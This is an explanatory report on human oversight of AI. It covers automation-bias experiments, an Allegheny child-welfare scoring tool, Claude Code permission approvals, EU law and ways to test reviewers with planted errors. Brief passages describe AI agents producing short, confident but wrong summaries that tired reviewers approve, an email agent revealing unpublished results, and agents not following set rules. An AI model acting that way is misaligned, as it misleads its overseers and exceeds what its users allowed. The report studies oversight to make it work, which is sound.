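In an invented example, AI agents get 10% of claims wrong. A handler corrects a share c of the wrong claims and spoils a share s of the right ones, so the final error rate is:

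0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × s

Two handlers, Anna and Ben, each review 1,000 claims. Anna changes a lot and Ben changes little.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's errors corrected (c) | 60% | 30% |
| Share of correct results spoiled (s) | 5% | 2% |
| AI errors that remain | 40 | 70 |
| New errors the handler adds | 45 | 18 |
| Final error rate | 8.5% | 8.8% |

The two handlers have about the same total accuracy, so a manager who looked only at that figure would miss that Ben catches half as many of the AI's errors as Anna. If each AI error that remains costs the insurer $500 and each new error costs $50, errors cost $22,250 on Anna's claims and $35,900 on Ben's.

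An insecure employee might behave like either of them, so fear of losing their job could change the kind of errors that get through without changing the total number much.

Anna's habits also become harmful if the AI improves. Suppose it gets only 2% of claims wrong. Out of 1,000 claims, she now corrects 12 of its 20 errors but introduces 49 new ones, so 57 claims end up wrong.

### More confident and slightly less accurate

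Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured uptake, confidence and accuracy in the same experiment. Their 292 participants came from a university subject pool in Zurich. Most were students, and the average age was 24. As in the earlier forecasting experiments, they predicted the maths percentiles of American high school students. They could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy.

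Before each block of five predictions, participants chose whether to get recommendations from an algorithm or from another person. They knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and the researchers had selected human recommendations that nearly matched the algorithm's. Some participants had to submit the recommendations unchanged, and others could adjust them freely.

| | Had to submit the recommendation | Could adjust it |
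|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm over a person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in their predictions (0 to 100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

People who could adjust the recommendations were more confident in their predictions but slightly less accurate. Participants got no feedback during the task, so they couldn't discover this. Many reviewers at work also rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong.

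The 7-point rise in uptake may not come from control alone. People who could adjust the recommendations knew they would receive them from their chosen source only 60% of the time, so their choice mattered less than it did for the others.

The loss of accuracy was also small. Participants who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them, and the average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged recommendations as zero. These changes raised the average error by only 0.6, so many of them must have helped.

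Participants also made fewer and smaller changes where the recommendation was furthest from the truth. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the rest. When they made a change, they moved the worst recommendations by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake".

However, nothing on the screen could have revealed most of the large errors. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the algorithm used, and a large error usually meant that the student had done much better or worse than those facts suggested. We can therefore learn little from this result about people who have evidence against the AI and ignore it. It is more relevant to a reviewer who has no information beyond what the system had, such as a claims handler who reads an AI agent's summary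 and doesn't open the file.

The experiment partly supports the reassurance prediction, that people who feel in control become more confident and check less. Confidence rose, but the people who had to submit the recommendations couldn't act on any doubts, so there was no checking to compare. Sele and Chugunova also varied how much control people had but didn't ask how much control they felt they had.

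### Judging before seeing the advice

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave people evidence that contradicted the AI. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain, recruited on Prolific, judged three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

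Half of the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their own judgement before they saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it.

In the third case, 66% of those who had not yet seen the AI's rating judged in line with the witnesses, compared with 37% of those who had seen it. Judging first therefore protected people's initial opinion from the AI's mistake. But after they saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had started with the AI's rating.

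Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's wrong rating, and 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. They had apparently noticed that something was wrong but settled on a rating between the witnesses' accounts and the AI's. A claims handler might do the same by halving a payout that she should have either approved in full or refused. Her decision would appear as a correction in a record of overrides, although the customer would still get the wrong amount.

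Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had. Again, the advantage of judging first disappeared once everyone had seen the AI's rating. Only 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others corrected all three errors.

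People who judge first do more of the work themselves, and doing more of the work strengthened the sense of agency in the flight simulator experiment. Judging first may have had the same effect in Agudo and colleagues' experiment, but they didn't measure agency. If it did, the stronger sense of agency didn't help people resist the AI's mistakes.

The participants also disagreed much more often than officials who use RisCanvi, the Catalan system for assessing prisoners that inspired the experiment, who disagree with it 3.2% of the time. Volunteers have no manager to answer to and no backlog, so the experiments may overstate how often people overrule a system at work.

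### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong.

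In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the estimates were 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. If so, an employer worried about automation bias might be worrying about the smaller problem.

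However, the figures for rejected advice are probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their number of trials equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Only about half of that advice was correct, so a rate of 45% across all trials would mean people rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. People may still have shown some algorithm aversion, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it was more common than automation bias.

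The difference between cadets and civilians in accepting wrong advice is more believable, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped. But cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52%, and people who know the answer are harder to mislead. The adjustment for practice scores may not have removed this advantage. The cadets also took part later, in 2025 rather than 2022, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes more familiar.

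Cadets took information about reliability into account. They changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from a source that had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6% of those from a source still being tested. Civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. The cadets' approach is useful in a reviewer because relying on advice in proportion to its quality can reduce both kinds of mistake.

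### Teachers and strict marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece on marking, a task in their own field. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which ones were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI.

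When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. The researchers estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%, in a regression. When the suggestion was too lenient, the source made no significant difference.

Teachers corrected only part of the error even when it came from a colleague. The mark of 5 was 3 points from the fair mark, and they closed roughly half of that gap, although anyone could have worked out the fair mark by counting. Some may have disagreed that each answer was worth two points. The teachers also had little at stake, since the student was fictional and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

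The result for harsh marks suggests that people may take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. In insurance, this would make wrongful refusals harder to catch than overpayments. Customers can appeal a refusal, but some won't. Teachers who saw the AI as more able and more responsible for the mark tended to change its harsh mark less, and the researchers estimate that these perceptions explain more than half of the effect. This fits the responsibility prediction, because a reviewer who holds the system responsible has less reason to check. But teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, so some may have been justifying their marking.

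### Reviewers who like AI

Teachers who deferred most to the AI's harsh marks were younger, highly educated and confident with technology. An employer might well choose such people to oversee a new system. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Some had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, so the task couldn't have influenced their answers. Sceptics detected more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation relied too much on the AI.

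People's satisfaction with an AI is also a poor guide to how well they check its advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people who accepted more of an AI's biased advice, and so made more mistakes, tended to rate the AI as more helpful (a correlation of 0.43).

These studies didn't randomly assign people's attitudes, so sceptics may just be more careful people. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat workers' acceptance of AI as evidence that they oversee it well. If an insurer moved its most doubtful claims handlers off a project because they slowed it down, it might lose the people who catch the most errors. But a handler who distrusted everything would spoil many correct results, like Anna in the invented example.

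### Supervising an agent on the web

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people supervising an AI agent that uses websites. The researchers built 16 mock websites, each with one *dark pattern*, a design that manipulates users, such as a ticked box that shares their data unless they untick it. Twenty-two participants each did eight tasks by themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. While watching, they could pause the video, let the agent continue or reject its actions by skipping the task.

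Tang and colleagues' figures show that people were better at avoiding dark patterns when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone in ten of the 16 tasks, no different in four and worse in two, although the researchers write that people did better in 14. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by about 9 percentage points. The largest gain was for pre-ticked boxes, which 33% of people avoided when working alone and 80% avoided when supervising.

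People nevertheless felt less in control when supervising. In interviews, participants objected when the agent chose between several reasonable products without asking them. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had done something. Participants also noticed manipulation less often when supervising, reporting none in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone.

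These people therefore felt less in control but performed better, the opposite of what critics of reassuring interfaces fear. Their feeling was accurate, because they could stop the agent but couldn't take over from it, and the agent had already narrowed down what they saw.

Much of the improvement probably came from Operator rather than from the people supervising it. Tang and colleagues had chosen it because it did best in an earlier test, in which it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When people supervised it, those five, which depended most on the person's decision, had the lowest success rates, from 25% to 82%.

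On one website, for example, a design made people think they had to register an account. Only 25% of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone. The samples are too small to show that supervising made people worse at this, but the results show that asking people for confirmation does not guarantee a careful answer.

Participants also sometimes avoided a trap without noticing it, by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This caution had no downside in the experiment, which didn't measure the harm of stopping unnecessarily. A claims handler who stopped every file that looked slightly odd would delay many correct payouts.

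### Feeling in control with the same power

No completed experiment appears to have given all participants the same power over an AI, varied only how much control they felt, and counted the AI errors they caught. A pilot study by Oz, Karran and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of User Control in Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration Effectiveness*, comes closest.

Oz and colleagues planned to recruit 100 people to forecast weekly demand for ice cream using business software. Before each forecast, one group sets three parameters for the AI, such as how much weight to give seasonal patterns, while the other group waits at a loading page. The AI gives the same forecast whatever settings people choose. Everyone can override the forecast, and in 15 of the 70 rounds the AI is badly wrong.

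The report gives results for only four participants. The two who could set parameters changed the AI's forecasts by 128 units on average and made a profit of €699 in the simulation, while the two who couldn't changed them by 149 units and made €396. With two people in each group, one good forecaster could explain the whole difference. The report also doesn't give separate results for the rounds in which the AI was wrong. Smaller changes help when the forecast is right but hurt when it is wrong, so the average can't show whether either group caught more errors.

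Setting the parameters also makes people think about how demand works, and Oz and colleagues expect this to help them spot errors. If the full experiment finds that setting the parameters helps, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the feeling of control or the extra thought. Adding a third group that answers questions about seasonal patterns, without believing that the answers change the AI, could settle this.

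Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, completed a larger experiment with settings that did nothing, but didn't test error detection. Their 181 participants rated how well three fictional applicants suited a job, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their rating. One group could first tell the AI which qualities to prioritise. To measure use of the advice, the researchers calculated how far people moved towards it:

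Weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (AI's rating − first rating)

Someone who first gave an applicant 60, saw that the AI gave 80 and settled on 66 would score 0.3. People who could set priorities scored 0.30 on average and people who couldn't scored 0.06, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence that false control makes people follow an AI more. The experiment had no correct answers, so following the advice more was neither right nor wrong.

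A third group read a false claim that an experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendations. They scored 0.33, significantly higher than people who had no settings and read no such claim. The result suggests that reviewers may be less careful when they believe someone else has checked, which would be a problem in an office where several people approve the same file and each relies on the others.

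Only one of these studies collected ratings of felt autonomy and measured errors in more than a handful of people. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that people who felt more autonomous while using AI support were less likely to over-rely on it (a correlation of −0.15), which counts against the reassurance prediction. But they were also less accurate overall (also −0.15), perhaps because they turned down good advice too. Each correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation between people. The researchers also didn't manipulate felt autonomy, so ignoring the AI may have made people feel more autonomous.

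| Study | What the researchers varied | Did they measure felt control? | Did they measure errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sele and Chugunova | The power to adjust recommendations | No | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Working alone or supervising an agent | Only in interviews | Yes |
| *Contrastive Explanations* | The kind of AI support | Yes, with ratings of autonomy | Yes |
| Zysk and colleagues | Settings with no effect, or claims about colleagues | No | No |
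| Oz and colleagues | Settings with no effect | Yes | Planned, with pilot results from four people |

The full version of Oz and colleagues' experiment would fill the gap in this table, but perhaps only for large effects. With 50 people in each group and 15 bad forecasts each, it could probably detect a drop in the share of errors caught from 60% to 40%, but might well miss a drop to 55%. If reviewers' catch rate fell by 5 points at an insurer that processes a million claims a year, 10% of them wrong, another 5,000 errors would get through each year.

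## Human oversight in working organisations and in law

Records from working organisations show how people oversee automated systems when they have real caseloads and supervisors, but rarely show what the right decision would have been. The two sets of records with the clearest numbers support opposite conclusions.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline a tool to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool turned public records about the family into a risk score from 1 to 20. When it scored the risk of a child being taken from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a call worker could decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

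A software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so call workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had seen and done. They studied 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out allegations that the law required the county to investigate.

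| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases, both before and after the tool arrived | About 45% |
| Labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | About 30% |

The staff used their own judgement as well as the scores. When a displayed mid-range score was too low, they were about twice as likely to investigate as in other cases with similar scores. They were usually right to do so, because more than half of these investigations led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of other mid-range investigations.

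They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these cases about as often as cases with correct scores. They also investigated more than half of the cases wrongly labelled "mandatory". Not all of those investigations were errors, because a correct score of 17 would also have signalled high risk, and the recalculated score was only a model's estimate of the danger to a child.

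De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the staff did fairly well. They heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which showed the right figures even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test which of these mattered and don't know whether people hired later would do as well. Project Nemo's claims handlers may lack the independent information that the call workers had.

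The staff corrected individual cases but apparently didn't notice the fault that caused the errors. The tool showed them only a score, not the figures behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the figures might have exposed the fault, but might also have led staff to trust the figures and stop opening the records.

### Clicking through an agent's requests

In manual mode, the programming agent Claude Code asks its user for permission before running many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were harmful, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

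A better test is to plant a harmful request. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But ordinary users' behaviour suggests a similar lack of attention. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files.

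Users behaved differently when Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of those rejections were probably requests for changes, not signs that the user had caught a mistake. Still, users reviewing a plan can check it against what they want, which they know well, whereas approving a command requires a technical judgement in the middle of other work. An insurer might similarly get more careful answers by asking a claims handler about one doubtful fact than by asking her to approve every step.

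The typical Microsoft developer in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey wanted to approve AI-written code before it took effect. If these developers handle approvals the way Claude Code's users do, the approval step may make AI more acceptable to them without catching many errors.

### The people around the reviewer

A reviewer's actions also depend on the rest of the organisation. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied this in consumer lending, using documents, roundtable discussions and expert interviews. They mapped the people and systems involved in a credit decision, including those who act long before a loan officer sees an application.

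One criticism is that most discussions of oversight neglect the reviewer's workload, stress, fatigue, aversion to risk and conflicting goals, which affect different people in different ways. A bank's board may also set values that its front-desk advisers lack the information to apply. An interface that explains each recommendation would not resolve a conflict between a sales target and a policy of cautious lending.

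The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof distinguishes nine roles for people in automated processes, including correcting errors, carrying the responsibility, and being a "warm body", a role that exists mainly to preserve a human job. Züger and colleagues build on her work and add the role of handling special cases. These roles need different powers. A loan officer who handles special cases needs to be able to approve an unusual applicant, while someone who is there only to carry the responsibility may have no power over the result.

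The study identifies what can influence a loan officer but doesn't measure how much each factor changes decisions. It is mainly useful as a reminder to ask why an employer keeps human reviewers. The employer may say they are there to catch errors when their real purpose is to reassure customers or take the blame.

### What European law requires

Two European laws regulate this kind of oversight. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people about whom organisations make decisions. The AI Act sets duties for companies that build or use AI systems, with the strictest rules for "high-risk" uses. An annex to the Act lists many of these uses, including recruitment, worker monitoring and credit scoring.

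| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make decisions about people | No significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers, which develop a high-risk system | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | From 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex |
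| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers, which use a high-risk system | Oversight by competent people with training, authority and support, and advance notice to workers | From 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex |

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, permitted by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

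An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by hiring someone to approve every automated decision. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by requiring oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about Schufa, a German credit-rating agency. As Züger and colleagues read the ruling, a lending decision can count as solely automated even with a human involved if that person "draws strongly" on the system's output. On this reading, a bank can't show that it complies just by having an employee who is able to overrule the system.

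The duties in the AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July 2026. The part of the Act containing Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for some other high-risk systems move to 2028. As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants to give its reviewers the authority or training that Article 26 describes.

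Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on it. But a warning in the interface may not make them less prone to this automation bias. Article 26 adds duties to monitor the system and keep its logs, which could help an organisation find out whether its reviewers catch errors.

Together, the two articles address much of what meaningful human oversight needs: information, ability and authority. The "support" in Article 26 could include time, though the article sets no minimum. Neither article deals directly with the reviewer's motive, so a claims handler with training and authority could still approve everything because she fears for her job.

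Under Article 26, employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk system at work. This covers workers on whom the employer uses the system, such as those whose performance it rates. A handler whose files the AI takes over may have no right to notice under this rule if the system only processes customers' claims. Handling spoiled-food claims is also not among the high-risk uses the Act lists. The duty to inform gives workers no veto, so their influence still depends on bargaining, as it did in the German and Norwegian call centres.

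### Rules that assume people can catch the errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green's main objection is that all the policies rely on people to distinguish an algorithm's good recommendations from its bad ones, which most research suggests people do poorly.

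He cites London police who trusted a live facial-recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often made the opposite mistake and used their power to overrule recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

Green argues that oversight policies can therefore do harm. When people have good reason to distrust an algorithm, an agency can weaken their objections by promising that a human will make the final decision. The human then fails to correct the algorithm, but the agency keeps using it. When someone suffers as a result, the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision.

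One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult a tool that predicts reoffending as long as they used their own discretion. The court was satisfied partly because the judge in the case would have passed the same sentence without the tool. Green sees a contradiction. If the tool must not change sentences, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change them, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply.

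A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how blame can shift. After police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but he and the vendors had more power to prevent the error by not using the system. Similarly, the bank staff who had to defend automated loan decisions were answering for a system they could hardly influence.

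The Allegheny study is the strongest evidence against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges it but gives more weight to the many studies that point the other way. Much of that evidence comes from tasks where people had no better information than the algorithm, as was the case for most participants in the forecasting experiments. The Allegheny hotline staff, by contrast, had a phone call and the original records. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that oversight fails when reviewers have no independent information to check the algorithm against.

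Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, present evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and get public approval before starting. He doesn't propose letting algorithms decide without people. The hotline might have met the evidence requirement, but only if the county had run a trial first. This approach would slow adoption and could block some useful tools. It would also make managers responsible for showing that reviewers can do the job they are given.

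### The appearance of control

In 2026, several papers extended this criticism to AI agents, which take many steps on a user's behalf. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more plans, actions and explanations than users can follow, so users approve requests out of habit. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill to judge it.

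They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat each approval as evidence that the agent did well and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, training will favour short, confident summaries, even when they are wrong. The loop is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for the earlier steps is programmers' accounts of their own experience. But the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is consistent with the claim that people pay less attention as they approve more requests.

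*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a person who is a necessary step in a process and a person who can correct it. It argues that someone who routinely approves every output is only a step in the process and provides no oversight. By this standard, level 3 on the automation scale, where a person must approve the result, may involve less control than level 4, where a person can step in but doesn't have to. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes a similar criticism about people whose life choices AI shapes.

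*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she saves little time, but if she only reads a weekly summary, she may learn too late that the agent has revealed unpublished results. The paper proposes that she set rules in advance about what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask, then inspect what it did and revise the rules.

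An insurer could tell its agents to pay small claims when the weather record matches the customer's address, never to refuse a claim, and to pass any claim with conflicting addresses to a human handler. This would give handlers fewer and more interesting decisions, as well as some process control if they helped write the rules. If managers wrote the rules alone, handlers would have less control than before.

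Setting rules can also create a false feeling of control. Baum and colleagues list four ways the arrangement can fail: the rules may omit something important, the system may turn them into the wrong instructions, the agent may not follow them, or the person may not inspect the results properly. A handler who has written careful rules might be especially confident and see little need to inspect the results.

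### Making oversight a better job

Work-design researchers study how the content and organisation of a job affect the person doing it. They reply to these critics that reviewers become bored and inattentive partly because employers design their jobs badly. If so, employers could improve oversight by giving reviewers varied tasks, some freedom over how they do them and evidence that their work matters.

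Faas and colleagues, who ran the 2025 grading workshops, turned this view into twelve design considerations, grouped under five qualities of good work: stimulation, mastery, autonomy, connection with others and tolerable demands. They also draw on a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own attention and the right intentions. A dull job can undermine her attention and intentions even if the interface gives her the power and knowledge she needs.

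The 12 workshop participants sketched interfaces on paper after trying to check the AI's grades. Two of the four groups left out an "accept" button for individual tests because having to accept each one would tempt reviewers to regrade everything. Others grouped unusual answers together or showed how certain the AI was, so that reviewers could start where the AI was most likely to need help.

Some participants also liked the idea of choosing the tests that were easiest or most fun to check. This would make the work more pleasant but could leave the worst errors unreviewed, so letting people choose which cases to review doesn't always improve oversight. The workshops collected design ideas but did not test whether any of them helped people catch errors.

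In the October 2026 study, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months as part of their normal jobs. The assistant helped 159 students on a university statistics course. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. From the start, the tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, yet many found the task repetitive and doubted that their feedback changed anything.

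In week 9, the researchers changed the interface and also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback.

| Change | What the tutors reported |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | They could focus on more interesting conversations, though the work was still repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community, but all but one rated the work as no more connected to other people, or less |
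| A way to message students | Some felt they could intervene more directly |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | One tutor valued them but wanted them more often |
| One revision of the assistant based on their feedback | At least one noticed the change, but doubts about whether feedback mattered persisted |

All but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. But the researchers introduced all the changes at once, had no comparison group and did not count how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. The study is better evidence of how the tutors felt about their work than of how well they did it.

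The tutors could choose their own methods but seldom saw their feedback change the assistant. Faas and colleagues conclude that the problem was in the oversight arrangement and that no interface could fix it.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Other designers try to keep reviewers attentive by making them think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of these designs, called *cognitive forcing functions*, in an online experiment with 199 people. One asked people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request.

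These designs reduced overreliance on wrong recommendations compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an employer that chose between interfaces by asking staff which they liked might reject the one that best protected its customers.

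In a later test by Agudo and colleagues, participants who judged first lost their advantage once they saw the AI's rating. The tasks and measures differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that recording a first judgement is useful mainly if someone acts on it. For example, whenever a handler's first judgement differs from the agents' proposal, an insurer could send the case to a second reviewer who sees the evidence but neither answer.

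Judging first also takes time, because the reviewer does much of the work that the AI was supposed to save. An employer could limit this step to large payouts, refusals and a random sample of other cases. The random sample would also give handlers regular practice at the whole task, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to prevent loss of skill.

### Checking whether control is real

Reviewers' reports of control are a poor guide to how much control they have, as the experiments with fake settings showed. An organisation can instead check what its reviewers can do and what happens when they do it.

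The most direct way to check whether reviewers catch errors is to insert known mistakes, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, and count how many they catch. An insurer might insert a summary that matches a claim to the wrong storm, leave the correct address on the customer's form so that reviewers can detect the mistake, and block the payment. The mistakes should resemble those the system makes and appear both early and late in a shift. The insurer also has to count the correct results that reviewers wrongly change.

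If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. It therefore makes more sense to pool results across a team than to rank individuals on a handful of cases. If the insurer also asked reviewers how much control they felt they had, it could begin to fill the gap left by laboratory research.

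**Time per case.** A handler who receives 120 files in a working day of seven and a half hours has 3 minutes and 45 seconds for each. If opening the original documents and checking the main facts takes five minutes, she would need ten hours, so the employer has made it impossible to check every file properly, however committed she is. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking the logs for two warning signs: review time that falls while approval rates stay the same, and review time that doesn't rise for more complex cases. Review time may also fall because the handler has become more skilled, so the logs are most informative alongside tests that use planted errors.

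An auditor could test whether overrides take effect by following 50 of them to the customer, to see whether the corrected amount was paid or another system or a manager restored the original. The auditor should also check whether anyone told the reviewer what had happened, and whether the same mistake came back the next month, because a reviewer who can correct a payout may have no control over the fault that caused it.

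**Whether objecting is safe**

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving an output and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. They also warn that monitoring is itself a form of surveillance and that employers may later use the data to judge staff. If a reviewer can lose her job for missing a canary (an error planted to test her), she may flag every doubtful file to protect herself.

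An employer could compare the pay, shifts and appraisals of people who often overrule the system with those of similar colleagues, taking into account how often their overrides were right. The recruiting director had formal authority but felt that every departure from the AI's choice needed defending, and this comparison might show whether the pressure was real. It would not protect a claims handler whose corrections help train her replacement. She would need a commitment about her job, which neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires.
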